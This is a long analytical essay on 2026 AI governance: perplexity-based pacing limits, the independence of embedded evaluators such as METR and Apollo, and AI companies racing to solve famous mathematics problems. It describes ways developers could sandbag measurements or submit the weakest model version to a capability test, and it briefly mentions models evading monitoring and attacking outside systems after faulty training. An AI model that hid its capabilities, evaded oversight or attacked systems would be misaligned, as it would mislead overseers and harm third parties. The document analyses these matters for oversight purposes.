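In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a measure that doesn't depend on test questions or voters. It concerns pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts text it hasn't seen, and lower is better. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as though it were guessing among four equally likely words. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity instead, which they call the loss.

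Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, suggests that developers agree on common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and commit not to cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a concrete milestone. He also published OpenAI's perplexity record, although he acknowledged that it gives competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands. Eight days later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argued more broadly for limiting how capable AI becomes relative to people.

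Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that perplexity has remained a good measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. But a developer close to a limit, unlike one competing on a leaderboard, has an incentive to make its model look weak.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's Jared Kaplan welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's loss record in return, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as a basis for limits. One, as summarised in 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), is that a developer can easily make the figure worse without weakening the model. A developer could do this crudely by mixing a little random guessing into every prediction during the measurement, then removing it afterwards. If this lowered the probability the model gives to each correct word by about a tenth, a perplexity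 of 4 would rise to about 4.4. An auditor would catch this but might miss a subtler change in training.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives another example. A model that never used the letter Z could still be extremely capable but would predict ordinary text badly.

Kaplan's second objection is that loss doesn't measure what models learn in reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A perplexity limit could have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing o3, the stronger model. Pachocki had himself listed progress outside pretraining among the proposal's problems.

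Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress would continue under a limit. Among open-weight models with the same perplexity, capability rose about half as fast as at the open-weight frontier, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If the same holds for the leading companies, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a limit could at most halve the speed of progress. The effect could be smaller because developers would move resources into reinforcement learning.

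Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on pretraining alone could push companies towards reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic has evidence that faulty training tasks contributed to its models' attacks on outside systems.

Kaplan would also track models' overall capability after training, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These measures would catch a model like o3, but developers could game them too. A company that had to stay below a capability limit could test 27 versions and submit the one that scored lowest. The companies also have a commercial interest in which measure they adopt, because a limit first restrains whichever developer leads on that measure. Larsen and colleagues still think a perplexity limit, as part of a wider set of rules, would be better than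 none.

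## How independent are evaluators who need the developer's permission?

An auditor could probably catch a developer that made its model's perplexity look worse than it is, but only if the developer gave the auditor access. A private evaluator needs the developer's permission to study an unreleased model, its training or the company's internal monitoring. The developer chooses the evaluator, decides what it may see, sometimes pays it and often has a say in what it publishes. Each of these powers can bias what the public learns, even if nobody falsifies anything.

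### How an honest report can mislead

Suppose five evaluators would honestly put the chance of a serious accident at 1%, 2%, 3%, 5% and 9%. Their average is 4%, but a developer that knows their past work and hires the most optimistic one gets a published estimate of 1%. This is similar to entering 27 versions of a model on a leaderboard, except that the developer selects among evaluators instead of versions. The developer may have a good reason for its choice, such as the evaluator's expertise, so the choice alone doesn't show bias.

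Even a careful evaluator can miss a problem when access is limited. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) repeats Marius Hobbhahn's point that testing just before release comes too late, and adds that many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every place where staff run the model. Apollo Research wants to do embedded work, so it has an interest in this argument, but the incidents of 2026 support the argument.

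An evaluator paid by the developer has a reason to describe a borderline result gently, because it may want another contract. An unpaid evaluator can have a similar reason if it depends on the developer for access, since losing that access would leave it with much less to evaluate.

A developer that controls what evaluators publish can bias their report without intending to, even if it removes only genuine secrets. If the clearest signs of rapid progress are in confidential training records, the public version will make progress look slower or less certain than the full version does.

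### Public promises and private negotiations

In September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed that every frontier developer give embedded evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. He also said outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and days later OpenAI promised "editorial independence".

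Both companies privately sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people who spoke to Reuters. *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the companies feared that findings would reveal trade secrets and that embedded evaluators would take what they learned to rivals. The parties discussed having company employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

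Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control until at least October 5, according to Stan's summary of the Reuters report. By October 8, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed. Anthropic told Reuters that the account didn't fit all of its work. It said evaluators it has worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish, but it reviews and approves reports by new evaluators while they learn how its models work. OpenAI said it didn't want to approve whole reports. It usually removes secret details, and evaluators may say when it has made large cuts.

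Reuters' sources were anonymous, but Anthropic's reply confirms part of their account, because a right to sign off on a report is a form of editorial control. The reported terms were an opening position in a negotiation, not a final contract.

The worry about leaks is reasonable. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March and tried to reach its internal data in May, though METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. A developer that shares training records with an evaluator has good reason to ask how they will be stored. Security is a weaker argument for controlling the evaluator's conclusions. In practice, protecting information and controlling conclusions are hard to separate. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that the information companies most want to protect can also be what an evaluator needs to judge a model's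 risk.

### The terms the companies announced

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on October 15, and OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators on November 16.

| Evaluator and company | Work | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with employee-like access assess risks | Anthropic can't veto conclusions but can require narrow redactions |
| Newer evaluators at Anthropic, such as Faculty | Embedded evaluation | Anthropic reviews and signs off reports at first |
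| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff spend four months studying whether models try to subvert alignment or control | It publishes reports and may explain the limits on its work |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Staff spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests | It reports to both the company and the public |
| METR and Goodfire at OpenAI | Separate assessments, each within an agreed scope | They publish independently |

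All four evaluators at OpenAI publish independently, but the company can redact confidential information and ask for delays. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also sets rules on disputes, conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods. METR works at both companies, so evidently neither banned an evaluator's whole organisation from working for a competitor, though either may still restrict individual staff.

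EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that METR's team at Anthropic has company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools. In *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Boero (2026) stresses that the company can't block the team's conclusions. These terms are stronger than Faculty's.

Faculty belongs to the consulting firm Accenture. The Next Web reported in September that Anthropic was paying Faculty while conceding that evaluation shouldn't work this way. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists financial independence among the things an evaluator needs. One contract can hardly make a firm as large as Accenture dependent on Anthropic, but the team that does the work may still hope for a renewal. The right to sign off reports lasts as long as Anthropic considers an evaluator new.

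The terms of OpenAI's pilot fall short of the "employee level" access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to outside researchers in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praises the choice of evaluators but notes that OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling the White House Accord and didn't mention Altman's pledge. OpenAI may see the pilot as a first step. It has at least agreed to let Apollo Research publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* likewise sets out the conditions its staff will work under. Evaluators with this right can warn readers that something is missing,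 even though they can't report on what they were forbidden to examine.

### Can METR afford to criticise Anthropic?

METR took no payment from Anthropic for its assessment this autumn, although it got free use of Anthropic's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). In August, METR reported that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. It therefore doesn't need Anthropic's money to survive, but it does need Anthropic's permission to do this kind of work.

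Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, partly because of social ties. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR, that it has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has.

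In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, and found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small survey of its own staff and had counted a missing answer as a no. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence from elsewhere, including its own tests. It published its original review beside one updated after Anthropic revised its report, and described the differences.

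An evaluator afraid to offend Anthropic would be unlikely to have published this review. The review is weaker evidence of what METR would do if it thought Anthropic should stop training a model, because METR has so far mostly disputed the company's reasoning and accepted its conclusion. Gyges is right about authority, since Anthropic could end METR's access, while a bank can't dismiss its supervisors.

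### Is AI speeding up research at Anthropic?

METR's assessment of Anthropic in autumn 2026 is the best example so far of what evaluators can do with deep access. METR's staff wanted to know how much faster Anthropic was improving its models now that AI does part of the research. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal records on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. Bot Mutiny estimates that the work took two and a half full-time people eleven weeks, or about six months of one person's work.

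Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic gave METR more access than METR had expected, but could refuse individual requests. METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's own scores.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Such tasks have a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. The team would not have been surprised by a multiple near 1.3 or 3.

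The main evidence readers can see is an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved on this index at 1.9 times the earlier rate, so progress that used to take 23 months now takes a year. The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, but it reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other reasonable assumptions, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9. It drops to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks.

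METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current speed-up. Faster growth in computing power didn't explain it, but one employee thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR gave this little weight, since working 12 times faster may only double the overall pace of research. A researcher who prepares an experiment in an hour instead of a day may still have to wait a week for the training run.

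#### What Anthropic removed

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes its main conclusions in full, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep its confidential information from speeding up competitors. METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

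Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the missing parts include an analysis of bottlenecks. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) That analysis would help outsiders judge whether the speed-up will continue, which matters more for policy than its exact size today.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. The first reason is commercial and the second concerns safety, and the redactions are consistent with both.

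METR's earlier study of whether AI agents might cause harm inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, conducted in February and March 2026, offers a limited comparison. The companies could approve which non-public evidence appeared, according to backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. Yet METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted, redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions. That study mostly produced safety findings, while the speed of research at Anthropic is a capability finding. Anthropic removed far more evidence in this second case, where rivals had more to learn. This fits its stated reason for the redactions and suggests that outsiders will see the least evidence on the risks of rapid progress.

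#### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In its public risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its work significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR could read, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Brinsa reports that METR used figures from the private report to calculate a speed-up of 1.97, based on one of the main indicators.

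The public sentence was true, since 1.97 is less than 2, but it understated the acceleration because a reader could have taken it to mean 1.2. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Only someone with the private report could have noticed the understatement.

The wording mattered because Anthropic's safety policy includes an early warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Both of METR's reports came out on November 5. Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress,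 not on what it had observed in current models. METR's review may have prompted the change, or Anthropic may have been about to make it anyway.

### What a reader can check

A reader can look up benchmark scores for Anthropic's released models and fit a trend to them, but the result is ambiguous. Mowshowitz writes that someone looking only at public models could argue for a single jump with Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. The case for a lasting acceleration depends on the unreleased models, where readers have to trust that Anthropic recorded the scores correctly, that METR would have noticed if it hadn't, and that METR weighed the hidden evidence well. METR says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. According to Brinsa, METR also acknowledged that the redactions left readers relying on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

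Ajeya Cotra, speaking for herself and not for METR, argued in September that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Outside scientists would still have to trust that an evaluator isn't lying, but they could judge its reasoning. She thinks these scientists should take part because they would suffer from a loss of control over AI and gain less than company employees do from faster AI development. Cotra also expects published evidence to expose weak evaluators. If an evaluator publishes only a verdict, nobody can tell whether its investigation was thorough or lenient, so a developer can hire a lenient evaluator without being found out.

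She accepts that full transparency is impossible. METR, for example, published its methods for investigating the Hugging Face attack, but not its code or the prompts it gave to AI models. Anthropic also objects on principle that some of the information could help criminals. That is a good reason to withhold a method of attack, but a weaker reason to withhold how much a company's research has sped up.

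Confidential review by officials could fill part of the gap. Mowshowitz supports journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would let legislators see the evidence without Anthropic's consent. A subpoena wouldn't help outside scientists unless Congress published what it received.

### Do companies act on what evaluators find?

*Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026, tried to measure this. Stephen Casper and three co-authors collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026, and identified 1,120 separate findings in them. Of these, 211 were unfavourable to an identifiable model or developer and described a problem that could pose a credible safety hazard by the standards of developers' own safety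 policies. The researchers judged that 179 of the 211 involved significant risk.

The researchers found no specific and proportionate response from the company for 154 of those 179 findings, or 86%. A response counted only if it was a public measure, such as a new safeguard, a change to the model or a restriction on access, that the company explicitly connected to the finding. Governments or other policymakers took up 40 of the 211 findings, but only one case involved binding action.

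The strict definition excludes fixes that a company makes quietly or announces without naming the evaluator. If developers had silently fixed half of the 154 problems, their true response rate would be about 57% instead of 14%, and the public record would look the same. They have reasons to stay silent, since crediting an outsider means admitting that they missed something. The study therefore shows that the public usually can't tell whether developers ignored a warning, but it doesn't show that they ignored 86% of them.

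### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Economists have tested how pollution auditors behave when the companies they audit no longer choose them, but no one has run a similar experiment on AI evaluators. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the environmental regulator of the Indian state of Gujarat. Industrial plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report the results to the regulator, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

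The two-year trial covered 473 plants. The researchers randomly assigned about half to keep the old system and changed the auditors' incentives in several ways for the rest.

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so an auditor could not win business by being lenient.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, so the plant could not withhold payment for a bad report.
- They sent other engineers to repeat a random sample of the measurements, so an auditor who invented a reading might get caught. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

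Auditors under the old system reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in smoke, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the reported readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new rules were about 80% less likely to pass a plant falsely. The plants then reduced their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations, mostly because the worst polluters cut their emissions.

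The researchers assigned plants at random, so the trial is strong evidence that the new rules caused the improvement. But they introduced the changes together, so the trial can't show how much each contributed. If the back-checks caused most of the improvement, paying auditors centrally would achieve little by itself.

### What would carry over to AI

Central payment would be the easiest of these changes to copy. The $71 million that METR raised is about 0.4% of Anthropic's revenue in one quarter, so a small levy on developers could pay for several such groups. The levy would help evaluators like Faculty most. METR already operates without developers' money, and it would still need their permission.

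Assigning evaluators at random would be harder. Gujarat had many auditors who could all measure smoke, but Anthropic and OpenAI have named only six evaluation organisations between them, and these specialise in different things. A lottery might send experts on biological weapons to study how a model hides its reasoning. EconoTimes quotes Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face as stressing that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Random assignment would also move evaluators between rivals, which the companies fear. A regulator could instead choose from a short list of qualified evaluators, which would at least stop the developer from picking the friendliest one.

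Back-checks work better for some parts of an evaluation than others. A second team could rerun a benchmark or recount a survey, and a recount would have found the missing answer that Anthropic counted as a no. But a second team can't remeasure the chance of a catastrophe the way an engineer can remeasure smoke. Two careful teams could read the same records and honestly reach different figures, such as 1.3 and 3. Publishing the evidence, as Cotra proposes, is the closest substitute for a back-check, because anyone could then repeat the reasoning.

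False reporting is probably less common in AI evaluation than it was among the Gujarat auditors. They sold a routine service, while METR depends on its reputation and has critics eager to expose any false report. AI evaluation is more likely to suffer from missing evidence than from fabricated results.

Gujarat's plants also faced a legal limit and a regulator that could punish them for exceeding it, so accurate reports gave them a reason to pollute less. Most of the AI risks that evaluators study have no agreed limit, and the Belfer Center's researchers found binding action in only one case. Evaluators with more independence would tell the public more about the danger, but a developer could still carry on as before.

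## What happens to mathematics when AI companies compete to solve its famous problems?

Evaluators can honestly disagree about how dangerous a model is, but a mathematical proof is either right or wrong. A computer can often check the proof, so nobody has to trust the developer about whether it is correct. This makes it easier to see how competition affects when companies announce results, whom they credit, which problems they choose and whether anyone understands the answers.

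### Two disputes in 2025

In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, and scored 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal. OpenAI announced its score on July 19, soon after the closing ceremony. Three former medallists had graded its model's answers. Google DeepMind announced its score two days later, with grades from the contest's own coordinators. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, wrote that it had waited because the organisers wanted independent experts to verify the results and the students to get their applause first. Noam Brown of OpenAI said an organiser had asked his company only to wait until after the ceremony, which it did.

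The organisers had reportedly asked the companies to wait a full week. If so, Google DeepMind was early too, though it said it had permission. The timing gave OpenAI the first headlines and took some attention away from the students, but it made no difference to the mathematics.

That October, Kevin Weil, by then in charge of OpenAI's science work, wrote on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists these problems, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". The label "open" on his site means only that he doesn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found published papers he had missed. Weil deleted the post.

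A proof checker wouldn't have caught this mistake, because it tests whether a proof is correct, not whether it is new. Bloom could have pointed out the mistake to OpenAI before the post went out. Finding forgotten papers is useful, since it saves people from proving the same thing twice, but it is a much weaker advertisement than solving ten open problems. Competition also helped spread the correction, because Hassabis publicly called the episode embarrassing.

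### A rumour starts a project

In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* described the proof as the first by an AI that mathematics' top journal would probably have published if people had written it without AI.

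By September OpenAI was trying the Millennium Prize problems, seven problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute listed in 2000. One concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. For about 90 years mathematicians had wanted to know whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. On September 8 OpenAI published a proof that it can if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, a version allowed under the official problem statement. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, OpenAI had first announced the result on a press call, before anyone outside the company could read the proof, and the published version made a narrower claim.

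OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) says the project began after the company's researchers heard rumours on September 1 that someone had solved two of the prize problems. They set their newest internal model to work on all the open ones, then concentrated on Navier–Stokes when it looked the most promising. A group of about 10,000 AI agents found the proof 88 hours after the start. OpenAI also mentions a jump in the model's ability, so it would probably have tried these problems eventually, but the rumour helps explain why it started that week.

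The rumour was about Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee who was working with him privately. They had proved a related result about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. The Pioneer's *OpenAI's maths breakthrough claim has become a fight over credit and trust* (2026) reports that they checked a proof by computer on August 22 and then tried to make it readable. They published on September 8, hours before OpenAI. Buckmaster said they would have preferred to spend weeks on the write-up but were under outside pressure. The race made them publish a worse paper, much as it did the structural biologists.

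OpenAI offered a joint announcement and recognised the pair's priority on their version of the Euler problem. Buckmaster alleges that an OpenAI researcher proposed leaving Alpöge off a possible paper because he worked at Anthropic. The participants give different accounts of those private conversations, but if Buckmaster's is right, commercial rivalry nearly determined who was credited as an author.

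Buckmaster and Alpöge had also used OpenAI's products in their research. OpenAI says that nobody there saw their work before they released it, and that its own Euler proof establishes a different result, one without an outside force. It considers it unlikely that de-identified data from their use of its products helped improve its models, but can't rule it out. Because the company owns the model, a mathematician who tries out ideas on it is now sharing them with a possible competitor, even if nobody at the company looks at them.

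### What the computer couldn't check about Yang–Mills

On October 26 OpenAI announced its models' proof that Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four-dimensional spacetime. Physicists had used the theory for decades without knowing whether this was true. The proof checker Lean verified every step. The result solves half of another Millennium Prize problem. The other half, the mass gap, is to show that the theory's lightest particle has a mass above zero. It was still open in late November.

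Lausson's *OpenAI affirme avoir résolu l'une des plus grandes énigmes de la physique* (2026) reports that only five physicists could read the proof at first, including Arthur Jaffe, who helped write the official statement of the problem, and the Nobel laureate David Gross. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls such manuscripts "a form of raw research data" and says the company had asked outside experts to act as shepherds, who would organise groups to understand the results. Within a day, nine mathematicians who advise on AI objected that there was no scientific reason for the delay and asked OpenAI to publish at once, according to Lausson's *« Aucune raison scientifique de retarder » la preuve* (2026).

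The committee did find a scientific reason. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the statement written in its code, but it can't check whether that statement matches the announced result. Suppose a company announces a proof that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but its file defines "prime" so loosely that every odd number counts. Lean would accept the proof, since any even number is 1 plus an odd number, but the original problem would remain unsolved.

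OpenAI's mistake was much subtler. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross et al., 2026) reports that the formal theorem was at first "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory it constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them. The committee also found that OpenAI hadn't properly credited the earlier human work on which the construction rests.

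The committee released the main Lean proof on November 10 and everything else it held on November 25, marking the later material as unassessed. It still thinks a short, fixed delay is useful, but says physicists should agree on the policy in an open discussion. It would apply the same policy to anyone, so commercial secrecy doesn't explain why it held the proof back.

Commercial competition better explains the order of events. OpenAI announced the theorem on October 26 and left the checking until afterwards. If it had waited a month, the committee could have corrected the theorem and the credits before anyone read about them. The delay would have done science very little harm, but a rival might have announced first.

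### Who gets the credit?

Haste is only one cause of poor citation. In October 2026, First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, gave five AI systems 24 hours to solve ten problems without human help. Thirty experts graded the answers without knowing which system had written them. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven problems but cited earlier work adequately in only four answers, even though no company was rushing to announce a result.

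A system called ProofCouncil, which runs Astra through a longer procedure, solved nine problems and cited adequately in seven. It cost $1,888, compared with $36 for Astra alone. Much of the difference presumably paid for finding and checking proofs. The cost of better citations is therefore unclear, but a company that can run 10,000 agents could afford them. The model leaves out the credit, and a company in a hurry publishes the result without adding it.

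Mathematicians and AI companies also disagree about who counts as an author. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorses and thousands of mathematicians have signed, reserves credit for people. OpenAI signs papers as a company, and Anthropic lists Claude as the author, according to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026). By late November, about half of new mathematics papers disclosed some AI contribution.

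*Navier–Stokes, AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026), an essay by an anonymous Belgian researcher, objects that "OPENAI" is the only author listed on the Navier–Stokes paper. This doesn't tell readers where the strategy came from, what the staff contributed or what the agents did by themselves. The staff made important choices in dividing the agents into groups, giving them different versions of the problem and passing useful ideas between groups.

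Naming only those employees as authors would overstate their role, since the agents found the proof. Naming Claude is more candid about who did the work, but a model can't take responsibility for an error or apologise to someone it failed to cite. A list of human contributions, with the prompts attached, would solve most of these problems with little effort. But a company has a reason to prefer its own name or its product's, because every citation would then advertise what it sells.

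Developers can also announce a result and withhold the method. Google DeepMind reported in 2024 that its AlphaProof model had solved three competition problems, but a journal didn't publish the methods until more than a year later. Jim Portegies, a mathematician at Eindhoven University of Technology, told Scientific American that "we retreat behind closed doors" because of the commercial interest. Peer review often takes a year, but an author can share a method sooner by posting a draft.

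### Why companies choose famous problems

OpenAI says it released the Navier–Stokes proof "to report on the substantial progress of our AI models" and won't claim the prize. A famous problem is better for showing progress than a useful but obscure one, because many people know that others have tried and failed to solve it. Companies therefore have an incentive to solve famous problems, much as they do to top a leaderboard.

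On October 6, OpenAI released manuscripts on several more well-known problems. The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026) replied, "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done," and accused OpenAI of ignoring its own advisers, the group that later objected to the Yang–Mills delay. The advisers had opened their first statement by saying that companies shouldn't test advanced mathematical problems on internal models.

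Nobody owns an open problem, though, and mathematicians have always competed for the famous ones without asking each other's permission. AI companies compete at a new scale. OpenAI tried every open Millennium problem in the same week, whereas a person might spend a career on one.

### Is a solved problem an understood one?

Three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known award in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). More than 7,200 people had signed it by September 16. The medallists accept that AI can now solve major problems and could speed up real understanding. They object to companies using these problems as a benchmark.

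The medallists argue that solving a famous problem used to be a reliable sign that someone had understood something new, because for generations nobody could do it without a new idea. Other mathematicians then discussed and simplified the idea until it fitted into a textbook, and some ideas eventually became tools that everyone uses. The medallists write that solving problems is only "a tool and proxy" for insight. If a machine can produce a correct proof that no person understands, people can solve the problem without gaining the insight.

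Critics of this race expect hurried announcements to leave no time to write a result up properly, identify the new methods or cite earlier work. Ideas that nobody develops never become part of mathematics. They also expect students to suffer, because supervisors often choose problems for what a student will learn by solving them. If AI agents solve a doctoral student's problem in a weekend, the theorem arrives three years early, but the student may not learn enough to become a mathematician.

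The declaration is a forecast, and the medallists offer no measurements to support it. They also have something to lose, since their reputations rest on solving problems that were hard for people. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, has the opposite interest. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), he argues that mathematicians already build on theorems they don't fully understand. In his view, a formally verified machine proof adds to their tools in the same way, and it would be a discovery if famous problems turned out to be easy for machines.

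Nguyen is right that a proof has value before anyone understands it. A mathematician who needs a theorem for another argument can rely on it, and one who was trying to prove the opposite can stop. But this is as much a reason to publish a careful proof as a hurried one.

The other response, by M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, blames universities. They have long judged people by their publication lists, so he finds it strange that mathematicians now blame machines for producing results efficiently. Pachter (2026), in *Align AI and Mathematics—to Something Else*, agrees with the medallists about the companies but denies that mathematicians have nurtured students and ideas as carefully as they say. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, likewise thinks the field's economics wrongly equated results with understanding before AI models existed. These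 replies cast more doubt on the medallists' account of the past than on their forecast, because a profession that already rewards output is badly prepared for machines that produce more of it.

People can also work out an explanation afterwards. In July 2026 a counterexample found with AI showed that the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra, is false in three or more dimensions. Tao soon published *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) to help others understand it. The Yang–Mills committee plans meetings for the same purpose. AI may get better at explaining too, but in First Proof's test even the top system, ProofCouncil, got negative average scores for the writing in a third of its answers.

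The harder problem is that AI can produce results faster than experts can check them. OpenAI's agents needed 88 hours for Navier–Stokes, while five leading physicists took a month to assess the first Yang–Mills submission and still had other submissions to review. Any organisation with such a model could create this backlog, but competition makes it worse when companies publish results in batches to show how far ahead they are.

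### What public ownership would and wouldn't fix

The Leiden Declaration warns that AI companies have a "strong commercial incentive" to overstate what their products can do. It recommends public investment in computing as an alternative to the companies' systems, according to The Next Web.

Mathematicians depend heavily on the AI companies. First Proof's test included only one open-weight system, and every answer it gave contained major errors. The cost of computing power also makes it hard to work without the companies. The Navier–Stokes project produced about 130 billion tokens (words or parts of words), which would cost $1.3 million at an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens.

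If a group of universities ran an equally strong model, they could publish the prompts and logs, and they would have no product to advertise. Mathematicians wouldn't have to give unpublished ideas to a company that might compete with them. The universities might still rush, since academics race for priority too, and students would still see machines solve the problems they were meant to learn from.

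The surge in papers would also continue. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 submissions for each of its previous two editions. The public list for 2027, *STOC 2027 Submissions*, showed 1,665 in November 2026, even though the organisers had limited each author to five. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the programme committee says AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The count doesn't show how many of the extra papers fit that description. But most authors are presumably academics who want publications and jobs, and they would have the same reasons to use a public model.

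The committee allows both authors and reviewers to use AI. It makes submissions public under the authors' names, so a careless paper can damage a reputation even if the conference rejects it. Each paper also needs a video of an author explaining the work. An author could rehearse an AI-written script, but would have more trouble answering questions in a job interview. *How Will We Judge?* (Fortnow, 2026) describes a proposal from a group of theory faculty that hiring committees test how well candidates understand their papers. Committees would also consider at most three works from July 2026 onward, alongside any earlier ones, so additional recent papers would not help a candidate.

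## Does deployment for profit crowd out ethical deliberation?

The mathematicians who told OpenAI they hadn't asked for its proofs were objecting to how a company chooses its projects. Critics of AI products similarly argue that a developer under pressure to sell stops asking whether it should build its products.

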